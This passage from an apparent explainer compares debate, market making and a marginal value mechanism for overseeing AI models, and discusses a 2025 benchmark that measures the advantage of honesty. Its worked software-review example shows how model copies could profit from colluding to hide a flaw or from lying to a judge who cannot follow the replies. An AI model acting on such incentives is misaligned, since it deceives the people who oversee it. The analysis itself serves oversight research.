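| Speakers | Two | One adversary, while the predictor forecasts | As many copies as expect to gain |
| Zero-sum | Yes | No | No |
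| When it stops | After a fixed number of turns | When the prediction stops changing | When the next copy expects to gain nothing |
| Who bears the cost of an argument | The developer | The developer | The speaker, through a lower reward |

The software example also shows why copies under the marginal value mechanism might collude. If the change were flawed and nobody mentioned it, the reviewer's belief would stay at 0.90 and the copies would earn 4 between them. If one copy exposed the flaw and the belief fell to 0.40, the payoffs would be −26 for the change and +26 for the objection, for a total of 0.

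Charging speakers for their arguments discourages wasteful spending but can leave false objections unanswered. If the empty-basket test costs 3 to write, the copy that writes it earns 7 − 3 = 4. If it costs more than 7, no copy will write it and the false objection will stand, which is the cost-of-defence problem. A debater would write the test whatever it cost, because the usual reward ignores effort. This protects the sound change, but the developer could spend 100 to defend something worth 10.

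### Is the market a generalised debate?

The 2024 sketch of a recursive market describes training on the market's profits as "a generalized form of Debate, except with proper incentives for the human rater".

As in debate, a good contribution to a market has to survive replies, and a market can also handle any decision and any number of speakers. But debate is not a special case of the marginal value mechanism, because payoffs in debate always total 1, while the mechanism's total can vary. With just one writer and one critic in the software example, the writer earns 14, for the change and the reply, and the critic earns −7. Their total is 7 when the reviewer accepts the change, and would be 0 if the reviewer rejected it. Proofs that rely on debate being zero-sum therefore do not carry over to the market.

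For the mechanism itself, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh claim only to have generalised market making, not debate.

The point about incentives is stronger, at least for a real market. The raters in the sketch have problems to solve and money to spend, so they lose by paying for bad information, whereas a reviewer in a debate may lose nothing by approving a flawed change. That gives the raters a reason to read carefully, but it does not help a careful rater who still cannot follow the reply. The incentive also works only if the rater bears the consequences. A rater who pays for information also has a reason to hold out for a lower price, which would reduce the model's reward for good information.

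Under the marginal value mechanism, the judge estimates the rewards but does not pay them, so the judge's incentives are no better than in debate unless the developer adds some.

Incentives for human raters may matter less if models do most of the judging. Kenton and colleagues expect them to, because one attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to assess quickly. People would instead design the rules of the debate and audit the results. A model judge has no money to lose, so a developer would need another way to make it judge carefully.

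### Peer review or prices

In a later post, Hubinger compared methods of training AI with the ways people make intellectual progress. He grouped debate with peer review because both reward whatever satisfies a judge. He was sceptical of this approach and thought pressure to satisfy reviewers had led to the replication crisis, in which many published findings did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies.

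He preferred markets, where investors can reward a promising idea before anyone knows whether it will work. He cited market making as the equivalent for AI.

Comparing market making to investing makes it look better than it is. An investor's profit eventually depends on whether the idea works, as Hubinger acknowledged, but the predictor's score in market making depends on what the judge ends up thinking. In this respect market making is closer to peer review.

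A researcher who works on markets for AI mathematics replied that peer review and markets are closely related. If rewards never depend on the truth, models can converge on a shared convention unrelated to it. The researcher therefore wanted experiments to settle some of the questions, and expected a small number of results to be enough, but had not yet tested this.

A trickle would not correct the reviewer in the software example. Suppose that the developer thoroughly tests a share f of the sound changes, that the critic cannot tell which ones, and that the reviewer stays at 0.40 on the rest. Under the marginal value mechanism, a false objection to a tested change earns −10, because accepting the change proves to be worth the full 10. The average reward for a false objection is:

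−10f + 26(1 − f) = 26 − 36f

The objection is profitable unless the developer tests more than 72% of the changes. Testing 5% would be enough to make it unprofitable only if each tested change counted about 50 times as much as each untested one.

Some questions have no decisive test at all. Another commenter gave the example of philosophy, where neither experiments nor markets seem to apply.

### Measuring the advantage of telling the truth

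The 2025 benchmark is a way to compare oversight methods by experiment. Most debate studies measure how often the judge is right, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that a method can score well just because current models are mostly honest. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would be very accurate while providing no oversight.

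The agent score difference avoids this problem by comparing the rewards for true and false arguments. With the scoring rule in their experiment, it simplifies to:

2 × (p(true) − p(false))

Here p(true) is the judge's probability for the right answer after the model argues for it, and p(false) is the judge's probability for the wrong answer after the model argues for that instead. These come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. A judge who believes every argument gives 100% both times, so the difference is 0.

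Suppose two equal debaters argue over whether the software change is sound. If the reviewer follows the reply, the difference between the scores for honesty and lying is 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8. If the reviewer stays at 0.40, the difference is −0.4, so lying scores higher.

The debaters in the experiment were two Claude 3.5 models, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. A model had made up plausible wrong answers to the mathematics problems. Debate's score of about 1.4 corresponds to the judge giving the right answer an average probability of about 85%, compared with 81% without help.

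Neither the number of turns nor whether the debaters spoke at the same time made a significant difference. Debaters who were better at persuading the judge tended to gain more from telling the truth, but consultancy showed no such trend.

The benchmark's software lets researchers add other methods, such as a market. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest giving each answer a value instead of marking it right or wrong, which would suit the marginal value mechanism. Researchers could collect software changes that hidden tests have shown to be sound or flawed. They would then tell one copy of a model to submit a sound change in one run and a flawed one in another, and let other copies respond.

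Suppose a flawed change leaves the reviewer's belief at 0.10, so that accepting it is worth −44. With a reviewer who follows the replies, a sound change earns 7, which is 51 more than a flawed one. With the reviewer who stays at 0.40, a sound change earns −26, which is still 18 more than a flawed one. But the model would then do better to submit nothing and earn 0, so a test should include submitting nothing as a third option.

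These differences are measured in the units of the decision, so researchers could not compare 51 directly with debate's 1.8. They could instead count how often honesty earns the most under each method.

An average can also hide a predictable error. If only a few changes affected the payment code, the reviewer's distrust of that code would barely change the overall score. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future studies also look at the worst cases, because even one vulnerable piece of code that the judge misses could do serious harm.
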